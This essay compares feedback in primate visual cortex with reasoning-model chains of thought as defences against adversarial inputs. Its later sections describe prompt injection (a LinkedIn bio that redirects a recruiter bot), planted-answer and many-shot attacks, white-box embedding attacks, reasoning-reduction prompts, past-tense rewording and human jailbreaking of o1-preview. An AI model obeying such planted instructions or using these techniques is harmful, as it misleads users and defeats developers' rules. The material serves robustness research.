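# Recurrent Processing in Visual Cortex and Chain-of-Thought Reasoning as Sources of Robustness: How They Differ and Which Lessons Transfer

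## How visual cortex and reasoning models spend extra time on an input

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone has altered its input to cause a mistake. Engineers have sought it for more than a decade, first in image classifiers and later in language models, with limited success. More processing time might help. People recognise objects in pictures that fool image classifiers, and human visual cortex keeps processing a picture for hundreds of milliseconds after its first response. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, resist some attacks better when they write more steps. If more processing time protects both, brains and models might share a defence.

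Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that if the brain could resist a given class of attack, that would prove a similar mechanism is possible in machines. Whether engineers could copy that mechanism into a language model depends on what visual cortex and reasoning models each do with the extra time.

### Inputs that someone has altered to mislead

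An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a system err, usually in a way that doesn't change the right answer. In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the altered one a gibbon.

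The perturbation size, written ε, limits how far an attacker may change the image. It is often the largest change allowed to any one pixel value. In the panda case ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Such a small change can matter because a classifier adds up many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a single linear unit, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who knows the weights can move every input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, increasing it by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so an ε of 0.007 shifts the sum by roughly a thousand times m. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less because its effects mostly cancel.

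This is a white-box attack because it uses the target's weights. An attacker without the weights can build the altered image on other systems and try it on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Transfer attacks still work on commercial models. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, used small pixel changes to make GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe a scene other than the one in the picture. Their best success rate was 97%, or 93% when they built the attack without querying the target. These models are more than a decade newer than GoogLeNet, though they are not the newest. Nobody has the parameters of a brain, so Elsayed and colleagues also relied on transfer when they tested altered images on people who saw each one only briefly.

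Attacks on language models mostly use words. A jailbreak is a request, normally from the user, worded to make a model break its own rules. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes prompt injection as an attack in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or a tool's output. In a harmless case from May 2026, a software developer tired of recruitment spam added an instruction to the "About" section of a LinkedIn profile for any AI reading it to address the developer as "My Lord" and write in the English of the year 900. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio to force recruitment spam* shows a recruiter's message that begins "My Lord Arthur" and continues in something like Old English. The evidence is a screenshot the developer posted.

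The recruiter's bot read the text correctly but followed instructions from the wrong source. This counts as an error only under a specification, the set of rules a model is meant to follow, including which text it should obey and which it should ignore. Instructions can reach a model from its developer's safety policies, the company that built the product, the user and web pages. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training models to prioritize the most trusted of these sources.

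Some specifications are clear enough that anyone can check whether an attack worked. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave models a sum to solve and told them to disregard any text between two markers, where an attacker had planted text meant to make them answer 42. But human graders often disagreed about whether answers to requests for help with plagiarism and other misconduct had broken the rules. Image classification has a milder version of this problem, since a doctored photograph no longer shows a real scene. Elsayed and colleagues adopt the convention that a label is wrong if it differs from the one people gave the clean picture.

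### The first pass and the return signals in visual cortex

Primates depend on the ventral stream to recognize objects. This chain of visual areas runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). According to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, by the end of the chain the neural response depends on what the object is and tolerates changes in its position, size, pose and background.

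In visual cortex, the first wave of activity peaks about 100 milliseconds after a picture appears. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* identifies this as roughly the time when the forward sweep should reach the top of the hierarchy. Feedforward processing is a single pass like this, from input to output with no return connections. GoogLeNet and most classifiers like it use only feedforward processing.

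Visual cortex has lateral connections, which join neurons within one area, and feedback connections, which run from later areas to earlier ones. Together they make up cortical recurrence, which keeps changing the response after the first feedforward pass. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) note that every feedforward connection in the ventral stream has at least one non-feedforward connection running alongside it.

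The purpose of the return signals is less certain than their existence. van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, argue that these signals let the brain improve on a first guess. In a faint, broken outline, for example, lateral connections first strengthen pairs of neighbouring edges that line up clearly. Weaker edges can then join because their neighbours already belong to a contour. Meanwhile, a higher-level guess ("this is an animal") can sharpen the response to lower-level details, and the sharper details improve the guess, until the whole pattern settles. Incompatible interpretations compete during this process.

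Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte acknowledge that a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be "unrolled" into a feedforward network with one copy of the layers for each step. In principle, a deep enough feedforward network could therefore compute anything the recurrent one does in a single pass. Recurrence still has practical advantages, since it lets the brain reuse the same neurons instead of growing more and stop early on easy images. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte cite a computer model that runs until its confidence passes a threshold, so it spends more steps on hard images.

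Experimenters use backward masking to separate the first pass from the recurrent processing that follows. They show a second pattern, the mask, just after an image to cut that recurrent processing short. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) showed people 24 photographs of everyday objects and followed each with a mask after either 17 or 600 milliseconds. People chose the right object about 79% of the time with the early mask and 88% with the late one. The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp and trained a program to identify the object from these recordings. Up to about 110 milliseconds, the program did equally well in both conditions. After that it did better on the late-mask recordings, with the largest gap at 230 milliseconds. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference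 to recurrence.

That reading assumes the mask does not affect the first pass, which is the usual view but not the only one. *Beyond core object recognition* describes an older account in which the mask's signal travels forward through a fast channel and disrupts the target's signal in a slower one, without any feedback. The masking experiment also used ordinary photographs, so it shows when later processing changes the response to an object, but not whether that processing would undo an adversarial change.

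### The written steps of a reasoning model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The system draws one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A chain of thought is the text a model writes this way before its answer.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, shows the company's model Claude finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Claude writes 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21, and answers 21. Each line after the first uses the remainder from the line before, so an error in the first remainder would have carried into the second line unless Claude went back and checked.

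In reinforcement learning, developers have a model write many attempts at a problem, score them, and adjust its parameters to make the kinds of steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presented a prominent example. According to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, that model's attempts were scored partly by fixed rules and partly by other models.

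Inference-time compute is the computation a trained model uses on one input. Here it mainly means the number of reasoning tokens, which nobody sets exactly. In OpenAI's current guide, a developer picks an effort level on a scale that can run from "none" to "max", though GPT-6.2 Astra, the model the guide recommends for most reasoning work, does not accept "none". The model then writes anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, with fewer on simpler tasks. Anthropic calls its effort setting soft guidance. A separate cap on total tokens is strict and covers both the reasoning and the answer.

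Outsiders rarely see the reasoning text a model writes. OpenAI's interface does not return it, and Anthropic's returns at most a summary written by a different model. The hidden text still takes up room in the context, which is all the text the network processes when it computes the next token. For an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser, the context also includes the tools' output. An agent may reason, call a tool, receive the results and reason again within one turn.

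### The two processes side by side

A simple formula for the cortical process is

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x)

where x is the image, h(t) is the pattern of activity across the visual areas at step t, and f stands for the effect of all the connections. Real neurons change continuously, so the steps are a convenience, and x holds still only until the eyes move, which they do every 200 to 250 milliseconds in natural viewing. A reasoning model draws its next token from

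p(token | prompt, tokens so far)

and for an agent the tool outputs so far join the prompt and the tokens to the right of the bar.

Both formulas apply the same function at every step, because the strengths of the brain's connections barely change in a fraction of a second and a model's parameters stay fixed while it answers. In the cortical formula, each step takes the image as input again and replaces the old state with a new one. In the language model's formula, each step adds a token, and the network processes the original prompt together with all the tokens generated so far. Some experimental models use latent reasoning, which repeats computation on a model's internal activations without writing the intermediate steps as text. Their updates have the same form as the cortical formula.

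| | Visual cortex | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Time scale | From about 100 to several hundred milliseconds after the image appears | Hundreds to tens of thousands of tokens; at 100 tokens a second, seconds to minutes |
| Form of the state | A pattern of neural activity that each step overwrites | A growing text, plus the activations the network computes from it |
| Who can read it | Nobody directly; experimenters recover parts of it with electrodes or scanners | The developer in full; users of most commercial models see a summary or nothing; anyone who runs an open model sees everything |
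| Who can write to it | The brain's own neurons; outsiders act on it mainly through what the eyes take in | The model, the developer and the user, and for an agent anyone whose text a tool brings back |
| How it was trained | Evolution, then visual experience | Prediction of the next token in existing text, then reinforcement learning on scored attempts |
| What counts as an error | Seeing something other than what is there; in experiments, departing from the label people give the clean picture | A wrong answer, or a breach of a specification that may itself be ambiguous |

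### Three positions on a shared defence

Few researchers have compared the two processes directly, so most of the evidence comes from studies of one or the other. This evidence is relevant to three positions.

One view is that extra processing defends both brains and models against attacks. On this view, an attack corrupts the quick response, and further steps let the system weigh evidence that the quick response neglected. Supporters can point to the images that swayed people who saw them only briefly, and to the finding by Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI that many attacks succeed less often when a model reasons for longer. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for prompt injection in open-source models.

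A sceptic can reject the biological half of that argument by saying that recurrence explains little of primate robustness. In the version of this view that van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe and oppose, a feedforward pass does the essential work of recognition, and the return connections handle auxiliary jobs such as attention. Maniquet and colleagues provide some support for the sceptic. They compared fifteen artificial networks on objects that were partly hidden, cluttered or scrambled. Recurrent connections brought the networks closer to human performance, but no more than extra layers did. However, they did not test adversarial examples, and a network that gains little from recurrence may be a poor guide to a brain. If the sceptic is right, reasoning models may still benefit from longer reasoning, but cortex has no recurrent defence for them to share.

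The remaining position is that both kinds of extra processing may make a system more robust, but in different ways. On this view, most lessons don't transfer because an exchange of signals inside a skull differs too much from a text that other people can add to. A particular lesson might still transfer, but someone would have to show that it holds despite the differences in the table.

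## The evidence that feedback in visual cortex protects perception

If cortical recurrence protects perception, people should be easier to mislead when they have too little time for it. With this in mind, Elsayed and colleagues showed people images briefly and then masked them, which should make the brain work more like the feedforward networks that adversarial examples already fool. This setup also keeps people from scoring perfectly on clean images, so a small extra effect becomes measurable.

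### Altered pictures seen for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues designed each altered picture to fool ten feedforward networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool a system the attacker has never examined. They put a layer in front of each network that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does, more strongly towards the edges, so that the attack would not rely on fine detail that a viewer would miss. They then adjusted the pixels step by step to raise the probability the networks gave to a chosen wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. No pixel could change by more than ε = 32 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, compared with a limit of about 1 in the panda example. Viewers could see the change, but it was small enough that someone with time to look would generally still name the right animal.

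The 38 participants sorted each picture into one of two classes: cats or dogs, spiders or snakes, or broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten high-contrast random patterns followed, lasting 200 milliseconds in total, and participants then had more than two seconds to press a button.

An altered picture might cause mistakes simply because it is a worse picture. To check this, the researchers also added each perturbation upside down, which kept the amount and kind of noise the same but meant it no longer lined up with the object. The original attacks fooled two networks that had not been used to build them between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped perturbations changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

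People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on clean ones, and more than on pictures with the flipped perturbation. The second difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). Not everyone showed these differences. Of the 35 people who sorted pets, 29 did worse on altered pictures than on clean ones, and 22 did worse on altered pictures than on those with the flipped perturbation.

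In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, participants might see an aeroplane, altered towards "dog" with a slightly larger ε of 40, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the perturbation only added noise, they would have picked the targeted class half the time, but they picked it more often in all three groups. This is the most persuasive result in the study, because poor picture quality can't explain why people favoured one particular wrong answer. Elsayed and colleagues did not test which features caused the effect, but they noticed that the perturbations tended to break up or strengthen edges and to change textures.

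In that condition the bias was significant among the quickest answers but not among the slowest. People who answered slowly had not seen the picture for longer, because the mask replaced it after the same brief exposure, so the difference does not establish that longer thought corrected the error. The researchers suggest that when the perturbation swayed people more, they were more confident and so answered faster.

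### What unhurried viewers show

These results come from hurried viewers. To argue that recurrence protects perception, one must also show that unhurried viewers resist the same pictures, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Elsayed and colleagues state that their perturbations generally did not change what people saw when they had no time limit, and invite readers to check this on the printed examples. Their figure compares short and long viewing for only one picture, a spider that hurried participants often took for a snake. The long-viewing result comes from an email survey of 13 people after the experiment. They also show an altered picture of a cat that they did not use in the experiment. The original already looked rather like a dog, so the effect of the perturbation is easier to see, even on long inspection.

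They infer from the difference between hurried and unhurried viewers that lateral and top-down connections are relevant to human robustness, and they offer two possible explanations. People with enough time may really be more robust because of these connections, in which case engineers could try to copy the mechanism. Alternatively, unhurried people may still be highly vulnerable, but to different pictures. An attack built on feedforward networks might not transfer to a brain that is using its recurrent connections.

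The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Every part of the attack, including the imitation of the eye and the ten feedforward networks, matched the brain's first pass, so it would be unsurprising if the attack stopped working once the brain went beyond that pass. Settling the question would require an attack that used the connections of a real visual system, including feedback, and nobody could build one. Later experimenters got closer by testing for bias in people with unlimited viewing time and by attacking IT neurons directly.

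The exposure time also barely varied. A stronger test of recurrence would be to show people the same altered pictures for several durations and measure how quickly the bias faded. Researchers have run similar tests with other kinds of difficult images.

### Hard images that IT solves late

Neuroscientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for images that might take more than a feedforward pass to recognize. They used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and planes. Most were computer renderings in varied positions against unrelated backgrounds, and 200 were photographs. Two monkeys and 88 people saw each picture for 100 milliseconds and chose which of two objects it contained. The researchers gave the same task to AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward classifier.

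They measured performance with d′, a score that is zero for guessing and rises with accuracy. They called a picture a "challenge image" if the primates' d′ was at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet's, and a "control image" if the two scores were within 0.4 of each other. This gave 266 challenge images and 149 control images. The researchers could not see any single property that separated the two sets. Monkeys took about 12 milliseconds longer to answer on the challenge images, and people took about 25 milliseconds longer.

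The team then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT. For every 10-millisecond slice of activity, they trained a simple program to identify the object from the pattern across sites. For each image, they noted when the program first matched the monkeys' accuracy. The median time was 115 milliseconds after the image appeared for control images and 145 milliseconds for challenge images.

IT began to respond to both sets at almost the same moment, so the 30-millisecond delay doesn't seem to come from something like signals from faint pictures taking longer to travel from the eye. A delay of about 24 milliseconds remained after the team equalized contrast and other simple properties of the pictures. The delay also remained when the monkeys looked at the pictures without doing a task, so it doesn't seem to depend on effort or on the task. The researchers estimate that each stage of the ventral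 stream takes 10 to 15 milliseconds, so the delay is long enough for at least two more stages of processing.

They also used the internal responses of AlexNet, a feedforward network, to predict how strongly each IT site would respond to each picture. Early in the response, feedforward networks of this kind accounted for about 50% of the variance in response between pictures, excluding measurement noise. By 150 to 200 milliseconds, when the answers to many of the challenge images emerged, they accounted for less than 20%.

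A masking experiment also supported this. The monkeys' accuracy fell more on challenge images than on control images when a mask cut the picture off after 34, 67 or 100 milliseconds, but not when the picture stayed up for 267 milliseconds. Recordings from people agree with this. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* reports that shorter exposures made the first wave of activity peak earlier but made information about an object's category emerge later. The researchers traced the recurrent activity to early visual cortex, where feedback from higher areas would arrive.

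AlexNet's poor predictions of the late responses in the monkey recordings are evidence that the brain does more processing than AlexNet, but they don't establish that signals travel backwards. Feedforward networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses better than AlexNet did and failed on fewer of the pictures. A small recurrent network also did better than AlexNet. The MIT team concludes that recurrence does much the same job as extra layers, as one would expect from van Bergen and Kriegeskorte's unrolling argument.

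### Silencing an area beyond IT

That requires interfering with a possible source of the return signals. In *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Needed by the Primate*, Kar and DiCarlo (2021) used a drug to inactivate parts of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain and outside the ventral stream. With those parts inactivated, they recorded from IT while monkeys identified objects.

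When the prefrontal area was partly silenced, IT activity carried less usable information about the object from about 150 milliseconds onwards. The monkeys did correspondingly worse on the images for which this information normally emerges late in IT. Both their IT activity and their choices became more like those of feedforward models.

This is the best evidence that feedback itself matters for recognition. If IT only passed a finished answer forward, inactivating a later area might stop a monkey from using the answer but should leave the answer in IT intact. The pattern also makes a general loss of attention or motivation less likely, since that should have impaired recognition of the easy images too.

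In *Evidence that Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Not a Readout of the Ventral*, a conference presentation, Wehrheim and Kar (2026) compared the two areas more closely, recording from 437 neurons in IT and 234 in the prefrontal area while two macaques viewed 1,320 images. Prefrontal activity did not match the monkeys' behaviour better than IT activity did, as it should have if the prefrontal area only read out IT's answer. Prefrontal activity accounted for about 10% of the variance in IT's responses, and for markedly more on late-solved images. When they subtracted this shared part from the IT data, the object became harder to decode, mostly for the late-solved images.

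The subtraction alone can't show which way the signals went, because information that the two areas share would disappear from the IT data whichever area had it first. The inactivation experiment indicates the direction. Together, the two studies are good evidence that signals from a later area help IT process hard images.

### How a feedback check could reject a false first guess

The monkey experiments show little about what the feedback signals do. Li Zhaoping, a vision scientist in Tübingen, has proposed that the brain uses them to check its guesses about what it is seeing (Zhaoping, 2025, *Vision*). The theory starts from a large loss of information. The eyes send the brain about a megabyte of information a second, but people can recognize only about 40 bits of it. According to the theory, most of this loss begins at the output of V1. Later areas have to guess from an impoverished signal,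 but they can query V1, which still holds more detail, for the information they need to decide between possibilities. If a fruit could be an apple or an orange, for instance, the query might be for its colour.

One example is the flip tilt illusion, which uses a pair of dots, one black and one white, on a grey background. People see the pair as tilted at right angles to its true direction when it is away from the centre of their gaze.

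The cause is how V1 neurons detect tilt. A neuron that prefers lines leaning counterclockwise can have a strip that responds to light next to a strip that responds to dark. If a black-and-white pair leans clockwise, its white dot can land on the first strip and its black dot on the second. The neuron then fires (r_a), even though the pair leans opposite to the neuron's preference. The same neuron also fires for two black dots or two white dots that lean counterclockwise. Two other V1 neurons distinguish these cases, because one responds only to the two black dots (r_b) and the other only to the two white dots (r_c).

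*The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field* (Zhaoping, 2026) describes a procedure called feedforward-feedback-verify-reweight. Suppose someone looks at a black-and-white pair leaning clockwise.

1. **Feedforward.** Only r_a gets past V1. Three hypotheses fit it: a mixed pair leaning clockwise (H₁), two black dots leaning counterclockwise (H₂), and two white dots leaning counterclockwise (H₃). The weight of each one is proportional to p(r_a | H) × p(H), which is how well it accounts for the signal multiplied by how likely it was beforehand. If the three are equal in both respects, each gets a third. Counterclockwise then has two thirds of the weight, and the first guess is wrong.
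2. **Feedback.** Later areas work out what else V1 should contain under each hypothesis. H₂ requires a response from the black-pair neuron, H₃ requires one from the white-pair neuron, and H₁ requires neither.
3. **Verify.** The expected responses meet the actual ones. In this case r_b and r_c are both zero.
4. **Reweight.** H₂ and H₃ lose their weight because the responses they require are missing. H₁ remains, and the percept changes to clockwise. If the result were still unclear, the cycle could repeat.

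The check depends on V1 holding evidence that the first pass left out, on the brain having an internal model accurate enough to predict the responses each hypothesis implies, and on the picture staying in view until the query arrives.

Rejecting a false guess also doesn't always produce a true one. In a related illusion, one eye sees a black dot where the other sees a white one, and the mismatch makes a surface in front appear to be behind. Feedback seems to remove the false depth, but the mismatched dots have no sensible depth to replace it. People who look for long enough cannot tell which surface is nearer.

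### Catching the illusion before the check

Zhaoping's theory holds that the brain directs these queries mainly to the centre of gaze, which would explain why people normally see the flip tilt illusion only in the periphery. Evidence from tracer injections in marmosets gives this some anatomical support, since feedback from the ventral stream to V1 was roughly ten times denser in the parts of V1 that represent the centre. The theory also predicts that people will see the illusion at the centre of gaze if a mask replaces the dots before a query can reach them.

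Zhaoping tested this on 15 people, chosen from 21 because they could do the task well with same-colour pairs. They saw a patch of dot pairs for 10 to 100 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and reported which way most of the pairs leaned. At 10 milliseconds, they were right about 60% of the time on same-colour pairs but did significantly worse than chance (50%) on black-and-white pairs. At 100 milliseconds, they were nearly perfect on both.

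The below-chance score matters for the same reason as people calling the aeroplane a dog. A mask that only made the dots hard to see would push accuracy towards 50%. To score below that, people must have received a misleading signal.

Zhaoping then fitted a simple model to the results. The chance of a correct answer after viewing time t is

A(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−S(t))), with S(t) = S_ff(t) + S_fb(t)

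where S_ff is the evidence from the first pass and S_fb is the evidence from feedback. Positive values favour the true tilt. For black-and-white pairs, the first-pass term settles at −0.484. If nothing else happened, people would be right only about 38% of the time however long they looked. The feedback term grows to 5.97. Adding the two gives about 5.5, which corresponds to an accuracy above 99%.

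According to the fit, first-pass evidence builds up over about 17 milliseconds. Feedback takes about 35 milliseconds for same-colour pairs, where it confirms a first guess that was already right. It takes about 90 for black-and-white pairs, where it has to overturn a wrong guess, possibly through several rounds of queries. These are viewing times before the mask, so they can't be compared directly with the 115 and 145 milliseconds at which images were solved in monkeys' IT.

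It is less certain how much of this is feedback. Zhaoping compared the model with a version that had the same number of adjustable values but only a single forward sweep, and the single-sweep version fitted about four times worse. But that version had no way to produce a misleading early signal, so it could never fall below 50%. The comparison is good evidence for an early stage that misleads and a later one that corrects, but the correction could come from a slower forward route instead of feedback. Someone who accepts the older account of masking, in which a mask disrupts forward signals, might prefer that explanation. The model describes what people reported and does not identify the brain areas involved.

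Feedback apparently discards misleading signals that conflict with verified ones, but misleading signals that agree with them can still add to the percept. When Zhaoping mixed the two kinds of dot pair, the misleading signals improved performance at short viewing times if they agreed with the true signals from the same-colour pairs. An earlier study of the depth illusion found a similar benefit even with long viewing.

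### From hard images to adversarial ones

The same check could apply to the altered cat. The first pass would give too much weight to "dog". Feedback would then compare the image with the edges and textures expected of a dog, and because most of them match a cat instead, the weight would shift back. This would explain why Elsayed and colleagues could mislead people who saw the image for 63 milliseconds, but apparently not people who had longer to look.

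The error about the dots, however, arose from what the brain lost on the way out of V1, and V1 still held the responses that could correct it. An adversarial perturbation changes the picture of the cat before it reaches the eye, so V1 receives the altered version too. Checking V1 again might well recover the right answer if the change is small compared with the cat's real edges, but it could confirm the mistake if an attacker has altered the details that would distinguish a cat from a dog.

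None of the experiments covers that case. The masking study used an illusion, and the monkey studies used hard images that no attacker had altered. Only Elsayed and colleagues used adversarial images, and they did not record from the brain or vary the viewing time systematically. The challenge images come closest, since a feedforward network gets them wrong and primates get them right. But the MIT team selected them from a fixed collection, whereas an attacker searches for the most damaging change that ε allows. An attacker who took feedback into account might find changes that feedback cannot correct.

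## The evidence that longer reasoning helps language models resist attack

In the experiments on cortex, nobody systematically varied how long people saw adversarial images, and nobody could build an attack from a brain's own connections. With a reasoning model, researchers can vary the amount of reasoning on the same input and give an attacker the model's parameters. Zaremba and colleagues did this in January 2025 with two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and their results are still the strongest evidence for reasoning as a defence.

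### More reasoning without adversarial training

The usual way to make a model robust is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. Ordinary training looks for a model f that makes the average error L(f(x), y) small, where x is an input and y is its right answer. Adversarial training looks for the f that minimizes

E[ max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ]

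where E is the average over training examples and T is the set of changes an attacker might make without changing the right answer. For each example, the developer looks for the most damaging change in T and trains the model on that.

For images, T can be the set of all changes smaller than ε, but nobody can list T for language, because an attacker may write anything. Developers train models against known attacks, and attackers then find others.

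Zaremba and colleagues did no adversarial training for the tasks they tested and gave the models no information about the kind of attack, so any gain in robustness could not have come from practice on these attacks. They only asked for more reasoning, as a developer would to get better answers to ordinary problems. Unlike many earlier defences, this did not reduce accuracy on normal inputs. Making models larger, by contrast, had brought little robustness on its own.

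### A planted answer of 42

The arithmetic tasks gave the clearest results. The attacker controlled only a marked space in the prompt, which the model was instructed to ignore. The attacker tried to make the model answer with 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer.

In one attack, the researchers filled the space with many examples of problems "solved" the attacker's way, because language models tend to continue a pattern. In another, a second language model wrote the attack, received a description of how it had failed, and tried again, up to 25 times.

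Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given attack length, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

Attack success did not always fall steadily as models reasoned more. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer, the attack rarely worked on models that did very little reasoning. Its success rate rose with more reasoning before it fell. Zaremba and colleagues think a model needs a certain amount of computation to carry out the attacker's instruction at all. If so, a little extra reasoning can help the attacker by making the model better at following whichever instruction it has chosen.

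One published chain of thought shows how a model can reject a planted answer. The attacker's text contained 22 multiplication problems, each followed by a claim that the user wanted the answer 42. The real question, outside the markers, was 66 × 53.

The model began by describing the prompt, including the repeated problems and the instruction to answer 42. It noted that all of this was inside the markers. It then wavered, asking whether it should answer 42 after all, and observed that this seemed to be the desired answer whatever the multiplication. Next it returned to the instruction to ignore the marked text, and concluded that it should treat the last question independently. Finally it did the sum:

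66 × 53 = (60 × 50) + (60 × 3) + (6 × 50) + (6 × 3) = 3,000 + 180 + 300 + 18 = 3,498

This looks a little like the feedback check that Zhaoping proposes for vision, since the system rejects a tempting first answer after going back to the input. But Zhaoping's query retrieves more detail about the dots, while the model already had the whole multiplication problem and went back for a rule about which text to obey.

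Zaremba and colleagues also tested models on a task closer to an agent's work. They gave the models factual questions that are hard to answer from memory, along with a web page that contained the answer. They planted instructions on the page to output the word "COMPROMISED" instead. With more reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. In a variant where the model received a series of web results, raising the number of planted instructions from 1 to 256 made little difference. The researchers suggest that other messages between the last web page and the final answer may have weakened the attack.

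### Attackers with access to the model, and human attackers

A defence may look strong only because the attacks are weak, so the researchers also tried a white-box attack, which uses the model's parameters. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers let the attacker choose these numbers directly, which ordinary users cannot do. They searched for embeddings that maximised the probability of a normal-looking chain of thought followed by the attacker's answer, then tested those embeddings on new problems.

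Without a size limit, the chosen embeddings grew to more than 1,000 times their normal size, and a modest number of them made the attack succeed almost every time. The researchers then capped the embeddings' size, much as ε caps a change to an image. More reasoning helped the model on nearly all the tasks, with or without the cap. With enough capped embeddings, the attack still worked quite well against the longest reasoning the researchers tried.

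One successful attack with an uncapped embedding shows that a sensible chain of thought does not guarantee a correct answer. The model was asked for the smallest positive whole number b for which x² + bx + 2008 factors into (x + m)(x + n), with m and n whole numbers. It listed the pairs of factors of 2008, found that 8 and 251 have the smallest sum, and correctly got 259. It then wrote a reminder to ignore the marked text, repeated that the answer was 259, and ended with "Answer: 42". The attackers had optimized for a normal chain of thought followed by the wrong answer.

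Attackers can also try to make a model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this, and it made attacks more successful, especially on o1-mini. This is further evidence that reasoning provides some of the protection. Their other attacks mostly did not work this way, since the amount of reasoning stayed about the same or grew. More reasoning helped on average but not in every case, and traces that were unusually long for their setting failed more often.

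In the most realistic test, 40 people tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's rules on erotic, illegal, extremist and self-harm content. The model ran at five levels of reasoning, and the attackers did not know which level they faced. The researchers randomized the order and rotated people between batches. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between all averaged close to 16, so the benefit did not grow steadily.

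The attackers collected 20 successful prompts at each reasoning level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels. These transferred attacks worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Some of this drop may come from the design, because the prompts tried at the lowest level had all beaten longer reasoning and so may have been stronger than those tried at the highest level, which had all come from shorter reasoning. The number of attempts attackers needed doesn't have this problem, and it also suggests that longer reasoning helps models resist attack.

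Although the models had no adversarial training, they had received ordinary safety training on the rules for this kind of content. The comparison between reasoning levels is still fair, because the same model did better when it reasoned for longer, with no change in its training.

### Four conditions for a safe answer

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model must meet to respond safely under attack:

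1. It can separate the parts of its context, so that it can tell data from instructions and tell more trusted instructions from less trusted ones.
2. A specification exists that sets out what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows the specification, either because it is in the context or because the model learned it in training.
4. The model can apply the specification to the case in front of it, including cases unlike those in its training.

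They claim that extra reasoning helps only with the fourth condition. They compare the specification to the law and the model to a judge. More time can help a judge apply a clear law to an unusual case, but it doesn't help if nobody has written the relevant law.

The arithmetic tasks met the first three conditions by design. Markers separated the attacker's text from everything else, the rule was to ignore that text, and the rule was in the prompt. The LinkedIn profile that made a recruiter's bot write in Old English had no markers around the untrusted part, and nobody outside the company knows what rules the bot had. If its developer never told it that profiles are only data, longer reasoning might only have helped it follow the profile's instructions better.

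The fourth condition can also fail to help when the rules are vague. One test used "misuse prompts", which ask for help with things like plagiarism. Filling the context with examples of compliance worked less than 5% of the time. Putting the requests in the past tense worked up to 25% of the time, and more reasoning did not seem to help.

In one case, the past-tense prompt asked how people had plagiarized academic work without getting caught. The model listed familiar methods, such as copying without attribution and rewording without citation, and wrote that understanding them helps prevent plagiarism. An automatic grader marked this answer as helping with wrongdoing. Zaremba and colleagues reasonably disagree with the grader.

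The results were worse when another language model could rewrite the requests freely. This attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Early on, it usually removed the bad intent and asked for general information on the same subject. The grader still compared the answer with the original request, even when that request clearly broke the rules and the new one did not. Zaremba and colleagues conclude that the grader and the models were using different rules, and that the models had not failed.

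This may make their claim too easy to defend, because one can call the policy ambiguous whenever longer reasoning fails to help. Zaremba and colleagues partly address this with a separate test that used only clear rules from OpenAI's own specification. Attackers could again write whatever they liked, and their attacks succeeded less often as reasoning increased. But the two tests covered different subjects, so the clarity of the rules may not be the only reason the results differed. A more direct test would run the same attacks against a vague rule and a precise version of it.

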